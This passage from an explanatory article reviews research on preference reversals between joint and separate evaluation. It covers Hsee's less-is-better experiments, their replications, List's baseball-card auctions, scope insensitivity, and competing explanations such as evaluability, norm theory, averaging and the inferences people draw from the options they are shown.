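| Ice cream, drawings only | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

In each row, the students who saw one option offered more for S and those who saw both offered more for J. All six differences are significant at the 5% level, whereas in each of Hsee's earlier experiments one of the two differences was not. In separate evaluation, the friend who gave the scarf also received a higher average rating (5.63) than the friend who gave the coat (5.00). The students who evaluated the scarf even considered it more expensive than the other students considered the coat, although the questionnaire stated the price.

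The changes in offers between separate and joint evaluation also roughly match what one would expect from the references. In the dinnerware experiment, only J compared badly with its reference, and its price rose by $8.78 when people saw both sets, while S's fell by $2.99. In the ice cream experiment without measurements, only S compared well with its reference, and its price fell by 42 cents while J's rose by 22. The version with measurements fits less well. J fell 2 ounces short of filling its cup and S exceeded its cup by 2 ounces, yet S's price changed by 70 cents and J's by only 19. Perhaps an overflowing cup is more appealing than a partly empty one is disappointing.

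Hsee expects the effect to be weaker among people in the ice cream business, who know what 8 ounces is worth without a cup to judge it by. They might price the 8-ounce serving higher even when they see it alone. Hsee also expects a weaker effect if both servings overflowed their cups, because fullness would no longer give either an advantage.

He also points out that none of his students violated the principle of dominance, which forbids preferring a dominated option, because the students who offered $2.26 for 7 ounces had never heard of the 8-ounce serving. But the two prices are inconsistent. Hsee assigned students to the groups, so the groups should have had similar tastes, and for people with the same tastes, 8 ounces can't be worth $1.66 if 7 ounces is worth $2.26. Dominance doesn't settle which price is wrong, and both may be.

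### What replications have confirmed

The gift study is the weakest evidence that people are making a mistake, because the coat does not dominate the scarf. Some people would find a scarf more useful. Hsee replies that he asked about the friend's generosity, which should depend on what the friend spent. This is debatable, because buying nearly the best scarf in the shop is a different gesture from buying nearly the cheapest coat, and a recipient may sensibly take that into account.

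It also has by far the largest replication. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) retested 28 published effects at sites in many countries, including this one with 7,646 participants. They adjusted the prices roughly for inflation and converted them to local currency where dollars would be unfamiliar. Participants rated the friend who gave the scarf 5.50 for generosity on average, and the friend who gave the coat 4.61. The difference is 0.78 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.83), slightly more than the 0.69 they calculated for the original. Few effects in the project replicated so well. For another study that Hsee co-wrote, on whether people are more likely to choose a film star's kiss over $50 when the prize is unlikely, the replication found a slight effect in the opposite direction.

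However, each participant in *Many Labs 2* read about only one gift. The project confirms that people rate the giver of the scarf as more generous in separate evaluation, but it cannot show that the ranking reverses in joint evaluation.

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated the gift, dinnerware and measured ice cream experiments in both modes with 403 people, after registering their plan in advance. The table gives the effect sizes. In separate evaluation, these are S's lead over J in standard deviations. In joint evaluation, they are J's average lead over S, divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences.

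| | S's lead alone, original | S's lead alone, replication | J's lead side by side, original | J's lead side by side, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 0.70 | 0.99 | none tested | none reported |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

In all three replication experiments, people who judged the options separately still valued the worse one more, though the ice cream effect was less than half its original size. The preference for the better option in joint evaluation replicated less well. People who saw both sets of dishes barely preferred the one with more good pieces, and the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.23) includes zero. In a 2025 conference talk called *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, one of the replicators suggested that the results may be evidence against the mechanism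 Hsee proposed.

That goes a little further than the dinnerware result supports. Six cups and one saucer may be worth almost nothing to someone who wants to serve eight people, in which case people who compare the sets should price them about equally. The change between modes is still large, because S's lead of 0.76 standard deviations nearly disappears when people can compare, and the evaluability hypothesis accounts for that change. But the replication weakens the dinnerware study as an example of a complete reversal, much as Wong and Feldman's replication weakened the programmer study. The ice cream pair still reverses, and S is most plainly the worse option in that pair.

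### Baseball cards and real money

The participants in Hsee's experiments were imagining their purchases, and a person who is not paying may not think hard. List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, looked for the effect in a working market, where collectors and dealers trade sports cards. The bidders in his auction paid with their own money. Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?*, review his results and report a second run with the same two bundles:

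- Bundle J: ten 1982 Topps baseball cards and three other 1982 cards in poor condition, with a total book value of about $18
- Bundle S: the same ten Topps cards on their own, with a book value of about $15

The three poor cards added some value to J, and a buyer who disliked them could throw them away. But in List's experiment, ordinary collectors who saw only one bundle bid an average of $4.85 for S and $3.06 for J. When collectors saw both bundles, they bid more for J. Dealers showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

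The second run took place at a card show in Orlando, Florida. Visitors inspected either one bundle or both and wrote down their bids. After the show, the experimenter ranked the bids for each bundle and drew one at random. Everyone who had bid more than the drawn amount won the bundle and paid that amount. Because a bid affected whether a person won but not what she paid, it was best for her to bid exactly what the cards were worth to her. The instructions explained this with examples. If someone won both bundles, a coin toss decided which one she would buy. The coin toss kept the groups' budgets comparable, unlike the $500 limit in the charity study.

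In List's experiment, each card had carried a grade for its condition from an independent expert. For the second run the experimenters cracked the protective cases open and removed the grades, so bidders had to judge the cards for themselves. The average bids were:

| | J alone | S alone | J beside S | S beside J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary collectors | $1.82 | $4.05 | $3.32 | $2.89 |
| Dealers | $3.36 | $3.52 | $3.48 | $3.21 |

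Among collectors, both differences are significant at the 1% level. Adding three saleable cards to the bundle cut the average bid by more than half when bidders could not see the smaller bundle.

List's version largely answers the concern that the three worn cards made bidders suspicious of the other ten, because an expert had already certified the condition of every card. Alevy and colleagues add that the poor cards conveyed the same information in joint and separate evaluation, yet bidders offered more for the 13 cards when the smaller bundle lay beside them. The gap between the bundles in separate evaluation was wider without the grades than with them ($2.23 against $1.79, p = .027). This would be expected if grades make the ten good cards easier to judge, but the graded and ungraded bids come from separate experiments, so the bidders may have differed in other ways.

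In separate evaluation, the dealers bid 16 cents more for S, a difference well within chance. In joint evaluation, they bid 27 cents more for J, a difference that is significant on one test but not on another (p = .14). Each group had 30 dealers, far too few to detect a 27-cent gap between different groups, so the dealers may have valued the bundles the same way in both modes. When 15 other dealers could buy either bundle for $3, all of them chose the 13-card bundle.

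Hsee's remark about the ice cream business anticipates this. Dealers know roughly what the cards sell for, so they have less need of a second bundle to judge the first. They also buy cards to sell and can ignore how a worn card makes them feel, while collectors may be buying something to look at. The experiment does not separate knowledge from purpose, and it did not assign people to be dealers.

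### Amounts that barely register

The larger serving can lose only if its extra ounce counts for almost nothing when people see it alone. The oil-pond survey, which Hsee and colleagues discuss, shows that quantity can count for little even when no reference makes it look large or small. From the smallest programme to the largest, the number of birds rose a hundredfold but the average offer rose only by a tenth, so the offer per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Economists call this insensitivity to scope, meaning that what people will pay hardly depends on how much they would get.

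In both cases the evaluation function for the amount is nearly flat. The three bird programmes draw similar offers because they differ only in the number of birds. The less-is-better effect could appear if the smaller programme also looked good against some reference. For example, if the survey had described the 2,000 birds as every bird at a certain pond and the 200,000 as a small share of a threatened flock, the hypothesis predicts that the smaller programme could attract larger offers.

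If the same people priced all three of the original programmes side by side, the number of birds should have more effect on their offers. The offers need not rise in proportion to that number, though, because people can compare the programmes without knowing what a bird is worth.

In the same paper as the Orlando auction, Alevy and colleagues tested a similar prediction by asking people in Maryland about two environmental programmes. One would clean up wetlands in the Chesapeake Bay, and the other would protect farmland:

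- Programme J: the full clean-up or permanent protection of 500 acres, plus the partial clean-up or temporary protection of another 50
- Programme S: the full clean-up or permanent protection of 500 acres

Some people read about a single programme and said whether they would contribute a fixed sum ($50 or $100 for the wetlands, $50 for the farmland). Across the two goods, 58% of the 100 people who saw J said yes, compared with 62% of the 95 who saw S, a difference well within chance. Another 89 people saw J and S together at the same price and could also decline both; 49% chose J, 26% chose S and 25% declined. Among those who contributed, the preference for J was statistically reliable (p = .01).

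This fits the prediction, but it's a fairly weak test. J adds only 50 partly treated acres to 500, so a group of 100 might easily miss the difference in separate evaluation even if people were perfectly sensitive to acreage. The type of answer also changed with the mode, from yes or no to a choice among three options. Surprisingly, about a third of those who contributed chose S, although J, shown beside it, offered more land for the same money. Some may have liked a complete clean-up with no partial one attached, or been influenced by S always coming first on the page.

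Flat answers may have other explanations. Some economists think that people have no real price in mind for such goods, and others think that people name a sum to express a general attitude, such as support for wildlife. A joint question would not entirely rule these out, because someone who has just offered $80 for 2,000 birds may name a larger sum for 200,000 merely to avoid looking foolish. A more informative test would do what Hsee did with the CD changers and tell people who see a single programme how many birds the smallest and largest programmes save. If their offers then rose with the number of birds saved, the most likely reason for the flat answers would be a lack of comparison information.

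Alevy and colleagues cite a 2001 review by Carson, Flores and Meade, in which most published surveys did find that people would pay more for more of a good. They also cite Heberlein and colleagues, who found that insensitivity to scope was widespread but linked it to what people care about, since respondents often focus on a smaller, usually local part of a larger good. A person who fishes in one lake may honestly value that lake more than the whole district.

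The question matters in practice because the two main survey methods for valuing the environment use different evaluation modes. Contingent valuation typically describes one programme and asks what it is worth, while choice experiments show people several programmes at once. Alevy and colleagues found few studies that used both methods. In those studies the two methods often gave different values for the same good, and not always in the same direction. Boxall and colleagues got much higher values in 1996 when they asked about a programme alone, which they attributed to people forgetting the substitutes. In the Maryland study, by contrast, people were more willing to contribute when they saw both programmes (75%) than when they saw only one (60%).

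## Other explanations of the reversal

According to the evaluability hypothesis, the reversal happens because people lack the knowledge to judge some values. But people could understand every value and still rank two options differently when judging them separately and together. They might combine the values differently, follow a different motive, or compare an option with something other than its rival. Researchers have proposed explanations of each kind. Most of them fit the quarrel between the neighbours, so distinguishing them requires cases where they predict different results.

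### Values that flatten out

Most people feel the step from nothing to $100 more strongly than the step from $500 to $600. If value flattens out like this, arithmetic alone can produce a reversal. Someone judging a single settlement has to put a total value on it, but someone comparing two can instead weigh how much more money J offers against how much less equal it is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sum of money is worth its square root, and that a homeowner who gets less than the neighbour subtracts half the square root of the shortfall:

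| | Own money | Inequality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| J alone ($600, neighbour $800) | √600 = 24.5 | −0.5 × √200 = −7.1 | 17.4 |
| S alone ($500 each) | √500 = 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 |
| J compared with S | +√100 = +10 | −0.5 × √200 = −7.1 | +2.9 |

S scores higher in separate evaluation but lower than J in joint evaluation. J's extra $100 is worth 10 when valued as a difference, but adds only 2.1 on top of $500. Inequality lowers J's value by 7.1 in both modes, because S has no inequality and the curve starts from zero. Any weight on inequality between 0.15 and 0.71 produces a reversal, so the result doesn't depend on setting it to exactly 0.5.

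This explanation fits the neighbours example well because it doesn't need the claim that people find $600 hard to judge, which is a little strained for something as familiar as money. It also predicts that an attribute should lose influence in separate evaluation when both options lie far from zero on it, however well people understand the attribute.

This explanation doesn't fit the programmer example. With square roots, the gap between 70 and 10 programs shrinks by about a third, from 7.7 when people compare the candidates to 5.2 when they judge each one alone. The gap between grades of 4.9 and 3.0 shrinks by about two-thirds, from 1.4 to 0.5. Grades should therefore lose more influence than experience when people see one candidate, and J should do relatively better alone, but the students' offers moved in the opposite direction. Measuring grades from a bare pass instead of from zero could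 make the explanation fit, but the result would then depend on where people think the scale begins, and so on what they know about grades.

A fixed curve also cannot explain why giving people the range of distortion ratings removed the CD-changer reversal. A square root flattens too slowly to fit the oil-pond survey as well. It implies that people should offer ten times as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000, but they offered only a tenth more. Curvature may still contribute when the amounts are familiar. One could test this by adding $5,000 to every payment in the neighbour study. The differences between the settlements would stay the same, but J's extra $100 would add only 0.7 to its value when judged alone, so S's lead in separate evaluation should grow from about 5 to 6.4.

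### What people want and what they think they should do

Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998), in *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, argue that a conflict between what a person wants to do and what she thinks she should do helps to explain preference reversals. On this account, attributes that people think they should consider carry more weight in joint evaluation, and those they want to consider carry more weight in separate evaluation.

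In the neighbours' quarrel, the homeowner's own payoff is the "should" attribute and equality is the "want" attribute. The wish for equality here is largely resentment of a neighbour who gets more, and giving up $100 to avoid that feeling is hard to defend. This reverses the usual view of money as the temptation and fairness as the duty. Someone who sees only J can rate it low as unfair without noticing the cost of acting on her resentment, which she can see when S is beside it.

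A 1993 experiment by Irwin and colleagues, which Hsee and colleagues review, is an even better fit:

- Option J: improving the air quality in Denver
- Option S: adding a video recorder to one's television

When people chose between cleaner air in Denver and a video recorder, they overwhelmingly chose cleaner air. When they considered each alone, most were willing to pay more for the video recorder. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people who had to choose may have thought it selfish to take a trivial benefit at the expense of everyone in Denver. Someone pricing clean air alone faces no such trade-off and may think only about what it would do for her. The type of answer also changed, from a choice to a price, so the switch from joint to separate evaluation may not be the whole cause.

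Hsee and colleagues call the want/should proposal appealing for trade-offs between money and fairness, but they don't accept it as a general explanation. Bazerman co-authored both the proposal and this critique. They object that one often can't tell beforehand which attribute people want to consider and which they think they should consider. An employer comparing the programmers, for example, might see the grade average either way. They also point out that the proposal doesn't explain why extra information about an attribute should eliminate a reversal. For example, the range of distortion ratings doesn't inform a student about her duties.

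The difficulty of classifying attributes matters because the two explanations often fit the same results. In a 1993 study, Hsee asked people about two four-year salary packages. J paid more in total but fell each year, and S paid less but rose. People who saw both slightly preferred J, while those who saw only one favoured S. Hsee and colleagues say that the total is hard to judge alone, while a rising or falling salary produces an immediate feeling. A defender of the want/should proposal could say that a rise is pleasant and a larger total is sensible, and the result doesn't favour either explanation.

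Reversals are hard to explain partly because of how the studies are designed. Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, point out that when two options differ on two attributes, a reversal doesn't reveal which attribute's influence changed. One may have counted for more in joint evaluation, the other may have counted for more in separate evaluation, or both may be true. Li and Hsee therefore distinguish evaluability from justifiability, which is how much people think they should take an attribute into account.

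A pair of options that differ on only one attribute could help distinguish evaluability from the want/should proposal. For example, two job candidates might be identical except that one is better looking. People can judge looks without a comparison, so evaluability gives little reason to expect the gap between the candidates' evaluations to change in joint evaluation. But most employers would be embarrassed to prefer a candidate for her looks, and they can hardly miss that they are doing so when they see both candidates together. The want/should proposal therefore implies that the gap should shrink in joint evaluation.

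### A large problem of a small kind

The options in most of these experiments are of the same kind, such as two candidates or two television sets. Kahneman and Ritov instead used pairs of unrelated public problems in 1994. They showed people headlines and asked how much they would contribute to a solution:

- Option J: skin cancer from sun exposure among farm workers
- Option S: Australian mammal species that hunters had nearly wiped out

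People who saw both causes offered more for the farm workers, and people who saw only one offered more for the mammals. In a later study with David Schkade, Kahneman and Ritov paired multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, among the elderly with the use of cyanide to catch fish on Asian coral reefs. In joint evaluation people considered myeloma more important and expected more satisfaction from contributing to that cause. In separate evaluation they favoured the reefs on both measures.

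Evaluability alone doesn't explain this result. Few people know how serious either problem is, so each should get a middling rating when judged alone. Hsee and colleagues therefore bring in Kahneman and Miller's 1986 norm theory, which holds that someone judging a single thing thinks of what is normal for things of that kind. People who see only myeloma think of other human diseases, many of them more common or more feared, so it seems minor. Those who see only cyanide fishing compare it with other ecological problems, and it seems serious. People who see both notice that only myeloma threatens human life.

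The structure matches the gift study, except that Hsee printed the price ranges of coats and scarves on the questionnaire, while people who read about coral reefs have to recall the range. Hsee and colleagues conclude that norm theory and evaluability complement each other, because the category provides the information people need to judge an option on its own.

Unlike evaluability, the category explanation predicts that the option that ranks higher within its own category will win in separate evaluation. Changing the category that comes to mind should also change the result. Someone who had just read about a dozen serious diseases might find cyanide fishing less important, even if nobody had mentioned myeloma. But category norms can't be the general cause of reversals, because people also reverse their preferences between candidates for the same job, who belong to the same category.

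In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes many reversals in law and politics to evaluability. One of his examples compares a human health cause (J) with the protection of dolphins (S). According to Conversable Economist's 2018 post of the same title, people who see the causes separately expect more satisfaction from giving to the dolphins but would pay about the same for each. People who see them together expect much more satisfaction from giving to the human cause and would pay far more for it. So only the satisfaction ratings reverse fully. The post attributes the reversal to category-bound thinking and adds that dolphins produce a stronger gut response when people think about them alone.

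Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov made the argument about punishment in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2002). They hold that a person who judges one wrong compares it mainly with other wrongs of the same type, so that judgments which seem sensible one by one form a pattern that the same person would reject if she saw it whole. Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes a suitable case, in which mock jurors set punitive damages:

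- Option J: a child suffers burns because a company's pyjamas were not fire-resistant enough
- Option S: a bank loses $10 million through another bank's dishonest dealings

Jurors who considered the cases separately awarded more to the bank, but those who considered them together raised the child's award above the bank's. Category norms may not have caused this reversal. Kahneman's own explanation is that the $10 million gave jurors a high number to start from, and the child's case had no such number.

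The same authors looked for this kind of incoherence in government penalties. Margin Notes, a website of reading notes that covers Kahneman's chapter, gives two examples: the maximum fine was $7,000 for a "serious" breach of worker safety rules and $25,000 for a breach of the Wild Bird Conservation Act. Different legislative committees had set the two limits at different times. Plausibly, nobody would have chosen these figures when considering both laws together. But maximum fines are weak evidence about psychology, because legislators may have had other reasons for the difference, such as how easily an offender could profit from the breach.

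### Averaging one list, adding up two

Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, argue that people tend to average the parts of a bundle of information when they judge it alone, but tend to add them up when they compare bundles. A mildly good item therefore weakens the impression made by a very good one in separate evaluation, but helps in joint evaluation. For example, a job applicant who has worked at Goldman Sachs would do better to leave out an earlier job at the Railway Credit Union if the employer will read her CV alone, but to include it if the employer will compare her CV with someone else's.

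Suppose a reader gives an article in a leading journal 9 points and an article in a middling journal 5:

| Articles on the CV | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| One leading | 9 | 9 |
| One leading, one middling | 7 | 14 |
| One leading, two middling | 6.3 | 19 |
| One leading, three middling | 6 | 24 |

Weaver and Garcia tested the idea on law professors who judged candidates for a faculty post. Adding middle-tier publications to a CV with a higher-tier one lowered the candidate's rating in separate evaluation and raised it in joint evaluation. In another study, each extra piece of mildly favourable information lowered the rating by a steady amount in separate evaluation and raised it by a steady amount in joint evaluation. Averaging doesn't quite predict the steady fall, since the average in the table drops by 2 points, then 0.7, then 0.3. People may be doing something less exact than averaging,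 such as marking the candidate down a little for each item that falls short of her best.

Averaging also fits some of the less-is-better results. The three worn baseball cards lowered the average quality of the bundle, and the broken cups and saucers lowered the average condition of the dishes. Averaging doesn't fit the ice cream result, because the ice cream has no parts to average.

The study is useful for comparing explanations because its participants were law professors, who know how to judge a publication list. If reversals come from a lack of knowledge, experts should show few of them. The card dealers in Orlando fit that prediction, but the professors' preferences still reversed. Perhaps knowing prices protects against reversals better than knowing how to judge people. A dealer can look up each card and add up the prices, whereas a professor has to form an impression of a scholar,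 and may take a middling article as a sign of what she usually writes.

Weaver and Garcia trace the effect to a shift in reference points. Presumably, a reader with one CV judges the middling article against the leading one, while a reader with two CVs judges it against the other candidate's work. Reference points also explain why, in Hsee and Leclerc's experiments, comparison helped low-quality products and hurt high-quality ones. According to *Weighing the Options*, a Chicago Booth article, the dividing line between low and high quality was a natural reference point. Two good products each look good against the usual standard, but side by side they are judged against each other. Hsee and colleagues agree that differences in evaluability don't cause this pattern.

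If the reference point matters, the number of options being compared should matter too. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports two studies in which a third option changed the reversal. Joint evaluation may therefore be more than one condition, and a reversal that appears with two options may not appear with ten.

### Thinking harder about two

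Another explanation concerns effort. Lemli and Landy propose that people who judge one thing at a time use simple rules of thumb, which favour vivid qualities, while people who compare use more complex strategies that give numbers proper weight. They cite studies in which people took longer over joint evaluation, compared the attributes more and relied less on feeling.

Lemli and Landy's experiment on cancer treatments used nine pairs of programmes for a fictitious disease called Celestroma. In each pair, J saved more patients and S removed a painful or distressing symptom. After exclusions, 49 participants rated the programmes in pairs and 77 rated them one after another. Half of the questionnaires described the symptom as a side effect of the treatment instead of part of the disease, but this made no difference.

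People who saw the pairs rated J as more ethical to fund, by about half a standard deviation. People who saw the programmes in sequence rated J and S almost the same. When the symptom was eczema, for example, the average ratings were 6.73 for J and 5.27 for S in pairs, and 5.88 and 5.86 in sequence. Lemli and Landy had predicted that S would come out ahead in sequence, so they found a shift but not a full reversal. They excluded about half of their 249 recruits for failing a question in which one programme was better in both respects, but the results were much the same with everyone included.

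This result fits the idea that comparison makes people more deliberate, but evaluability predicts it too, because few people know whether a given survival rate is good for an unfamiliar cancer. The test also can't show whether people respond to numbers as such, because survival was always given as a number and suffering as a description. Lemli and Landy acknowledge this and suggest giving patients' pain as a score out of ten.

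Studies in which both attributes are numbers support the evaluability explanation. The study of programmers is one example. Lemli and Landy describe another, a 2004 study by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues in which people judged health-care providers. Travel distance predicted their judgments better when they saw the providers in sequence, and the success rate of a procedure mattered more when they saw them together. Both attributes are quantities, but distance is easier to judge without a comparison.

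Lemli and Landy's best evidence about thinking styles comes from a different kind of reversal, in which only the evaluation scale changes. In two sessions at least 13 days apart, 138 students judged pairs of treatments, once by filling in a missing survival rate and once by either choosing or rating. Those who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking reversed less often (r = −.25), and those with more faith in their intuition reversed more often (r = .18), though both correlations are modest. In a companion experiment, 85% of answers favoured the more effective treatment when people filled in the missing rate, against 60% when they chose or rated. People in both conditions could see both treatments, so seeing both evidently doesn't guarantee careful calculation.

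### Donors who start to think about need

*The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, whose candy experiment produced a full reversal, also reports a study that tests more directly why people change their minds. In it, 586 British participants each received 50 pence, which they could keep or give to a UNICEF project. The projects had raised 10%, 50% or 90% of their targets. Some participants saw all three projects, and others saw one.

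Participants who saw one project gave about the same whatever its progress. Those who saw all three gave twice as much to the project farthest from its target (J) as to either of the others. The experimenters then asked how much each project needed help, and how clear an idea people had of that need, both on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Farthest project, alone | Farthest project, with the others | Closest project, alone | Closest project, with the others |
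|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift | 26p | 16p | 27p | 8p |
| Need for help | 5.84 | 5.92 | 5.59 | 4.70 |
| Clarity of need | 4.65 | 4.52 | 4.41 | 4.95 |

(All the gifts are smaller in joint evaluation because each person had one 50p to give and three projects to choose from.)

For the farthest project, people found need about as easy to judge alone as in comparison, yet its share of the gifts rose in comparison. This is puzzling if comparison helps only by making a hard attribute easier to judge. The figures for the closest project suggest an explanation still based on evaluability. Comparison made that project's need easier to judge, and people also decided that it needed less help. On this reading, donors already knew that a project at 10% was short of money, and they learned from the comparison that a project at 90% wasn't.

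The paper's other studies suggest instead that comparison mainly changes how people see the charity farther from its target. In a study with students and solar-lamp charities, comparison raised the perceived need of the farther charity from 4.13 to 5.32 and barely changed that of the closer one. In a study with a £100 prize to give away, perceived need helped to explain the shift towards the farther charity but not the shift away from the closer one. In that study, 52% of people who compared the charities mentioned need when they explained their decision, against 17% of those who saw only the farther charity and 23% of those who saw only the closer one. This suggests a simpler mechanism than evaluability. Comparison may remind people of an attribute they could have judged without it.

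The UNICEF participants also said how much donors should consider need, and their answers didn't depend on evaluation mode. The experimenters take this as evidence against the justifiability explanation. It's weaker evidence than it looks, because under the want/should proposal people may believe in both modes that need matters, but act on that belief only when they can see a needier project.

### Where evaluability is enough

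Evaluability alone explains the reversals for dictionaries, programmers, televisions and CD changers. The programmers are the least secure example, because Wong and Feldman found no lead for J in joint evaluation, but none of the rival explanations predicts the direction in which the offers moved. Evaluability also explains the results for medical treatments, without any need to assume that people think harder. It explains the ice cream result too, as long as people treat the cup as a standard.

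Evaluability alone isn't enough in other cases. Without category norms, it doesn't explain why coral reefs beat myeloma when people judge each separately. It also doesn't readily explain why law professors mark down a candidate for an extra publication, but averaging does. The donors' reversal seems to require an account of attention, at least until someone establishes which charity's need they see differently when they compare.

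Hsee and colleagues leave open whether the findings on the neighbours, with whom the research began, come from evaluability, from the conflict described in *Negotiating with yourself and losing*, or from both. Curved values could also produce the same reversal. Experimenters could use the method that worked for the CD changers and tell people who judge one settlement that most homeowners in such disputes receive between $480 and $620. If the difficulty lies in knowing whether $600 is good, J should overtake S in separate evaluation. If people resent the neighbour's $800, or if an extra $100 on top of $500 matters little to them, S should stay ahead.

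## Whether the reversal is a mistake, and which ranking to trust

An explanation of the reversal does not settle whether the people who show it have made a mistake, because some of the proposed causes might also be good reasons. Lemli and Landy think it is a mistake. One option can't be both better and worse than another on the same dimension, they argue, so anyone whose ranking flips between two equivalent ways of asking has departed from rationality. The argument has two premises:

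- A rational person ranks two options the same way whether she sees them together or one at a time.
- People rank some pairs of options one way when they see them together and the other way when they see them one at a time.

If both are true, those people are not rational, at least about those pairs. The argument relies on the requirement of procedure invariance. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) discuss it in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* alongside two similar rules. Description invariance means that equivalent descriptions, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, should lead to the same decision. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding a third option should not change how a person ranks the other two.

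A reversal doesn't have to break transitivity, the rule against circular preferences. Suppose an employer would offer three candidates $33,000, $31,000 and $29,000 when she sees them together, and $27,000, $30,000 and $32,000 when she sees each one alone. The order flips completely, yet neither list is circular, and no list of prices could be. So anyone who calls the reversal irrational has to defend procedure invariance itself. (Whether the employer could lose money by acting on both lists is a separate matter.)

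### What a second option tells the judge

Procedure invariance is hard to dispute if the judge knows the same things in both modes, but often she doesn't. *Learning What to Want* recounts a thought experiment by Luce in which a diner switches from salmon to steak when he learns that frog legs are also on the menu. He doesn't want frog legs, but he infers from them that the chef is more sophisticated than he had assumed.

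Sher and McKenzie applied this idea to joint and separate evaluation in *Options as Information* (2014), using Hsee's programmers. Suppose an employer has never heard of the programming language. If she sees only the candidate with 70 programs, she guesses that candidates typically write about 70, so this one looks ordinary on experience and weak on grades. If she sees only the candidate with 10 programs, she guesses that 10 is typical, so that candidate looks ordinary on experience and strong on grades. If she sees both, she might guess that 40 is typical, which puts one well above average and the other well below. Her belief about the other applicants changes between these cases, but her taste for experience stays the same.

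McKenzie and colleagues describe how Sher and McKenzie tested this. Both candidates had degrees from the students' own university:

- Candidate J had a grade average of 3.1 and had written 70 programs in a language called YT.
- Candidate S had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10.

Undergraduates saw one or both candidates, set salaries, and estimated the low, average and high numbers of YT programs among the people competing for the job. The salaries reversed in the usual way, and the estimates were strongly skewed towards the numbers the student had seen. The experimenters then gave each student's estimates as background information to a new participant, who judged just one candidate. These salaries reversed too, favouring J when the estimates came from someone who had seen both candidates and S when they came from someone who had seen only one. Since none of the new participants compared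 the candidates, different beliefs about the competition were enough to produce the reversal.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that procedure invariance is the wrong test when the setting carries information. They propose a test they call dynamic coherence, which requires a person's preferences to change in step with her beliefs, and the students pass it.

The experiment shows that inferences can produce the reversal, but not that Hsee's students, or the students in the first half of this study, set salaries by making such inferences. The inferences may also be reasonable but wrong. A real employer can treat an applicant as a rough sample of the applicants, but the experimenters chose 70 and 10 because they were far apart. McKenzie and colleagues accept that such cues sometimes mislead people. People misled in this way are wrong about the facts, but their reasoning is sound.

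Hsee's CD changer study fits Sher and McKenzie's account. Students who already knew the range of distortion ratings had little to learn from a second machine, and their preferences didn't reverse. The evaluability hypothesis predicts the same result, so the two accounts differ less in their predictions than in whether they treat a reversal as the judge's mistake. In Hsee's account, the hard-to-evaluate attribute gains weight in joint evaluation, whereas in Sher and McKenzie's the weights can stay the same while the judge's beliefs change.

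Inference of this kind can even make reasonable people choose in a circle. In a 2015 experiment that McKenzie and colleagues review, Müller-Trede and others offered people pairs of sound systems with three made-up attributes:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound Depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic Power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Someone who knows nothing about these attributes can see only which number is higher. A beats B on two of the three attributes, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If she weights them equally and forgets the earlier pairs, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A third of the participants made circular choices too often for chance to explain, and in a second task, where some values were missing, more than half did. So choices can be transitive within each evaluation mode, but comparing options side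 by side does not guarantee it.

Inference may not explain everything, though. McKenzie and colleagues also describe a 1997 study by Prelec and others that measured how adding a third product changed people's opinions of the quality of the first two. From this they calculated how much the third product should change a rational shopper's choices. A week later, the participants' actual choices changed somewhat more than that. The remainder may not be a mistake either. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, show mathematically that if a person can estimate values only roughly, and can also see roughly which option is higher on each feature, then adding an option can change which choice is best for them. They studied third options, not separate evaluation, but a person who sees one option alone also can't see which is higher.

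### Dominated options

This defence is weaker when one option is worse than the other in every way that matters. A buyer on the beach might infer from a 10-ounce cup that 10 ounces is the normal serving, and that 8 ounces is therefore worth less than the going price. That belief could reasonably lower her offer, since she can buy ice cream elsewhere. But it has no bearing on how much she will enjoy 8 ounces, and buyers who reason this way still offer more for the smaller serving. At best, they have drawn a false conclusion from the size of the cup. It is harder to say what inference would justify a lower offer for the larger set of dinnerware or the larger bundle of baseball cards.

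In *Gamble Evaluation and Evoked Reference Sets* (McKenzie and Sher, 2016), one group rates a gamble with a chance of winning $9 as only moderately attractive. Another group rates the same gamble with an added chance of losing 5 cents as much more attractive, although it is strictly worse. Earlier researchers suggested that the tiny loss makes it easier to feel how good $9 is. McKenzie and Sher suggest instead that each gamble brings to mind a different set of other gambles, and that people judge it against that set.

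If so, the ratings need not conflict, because "attractive" may mean attractive for a gamble of that kind. Likewise, the friend who gave a scarf may have been rated generous for someone giving a scarf. But this defends only ratings. Two offers in dollars are on the same scale, and the collectors who bid less for thirteen cards than for ten were bidding real money.

### Two groups or one person

The premise that people hold both rankings also needs care. Most of the evidence compares groups, and a group's average can reverse even if nobody changes her mind about which option is better. In this invented example, half of the employers are like Ann and half are like Beth, and the figures are salary offers in thousands of dollars:

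| | J, beside S | S, beside J | J alone | S alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 36 | 28 | 30 | 29 |
| Beth | 30 | 32 | 24 | 36 |
| Average | 33 | 30 | 27 | 32.5 |

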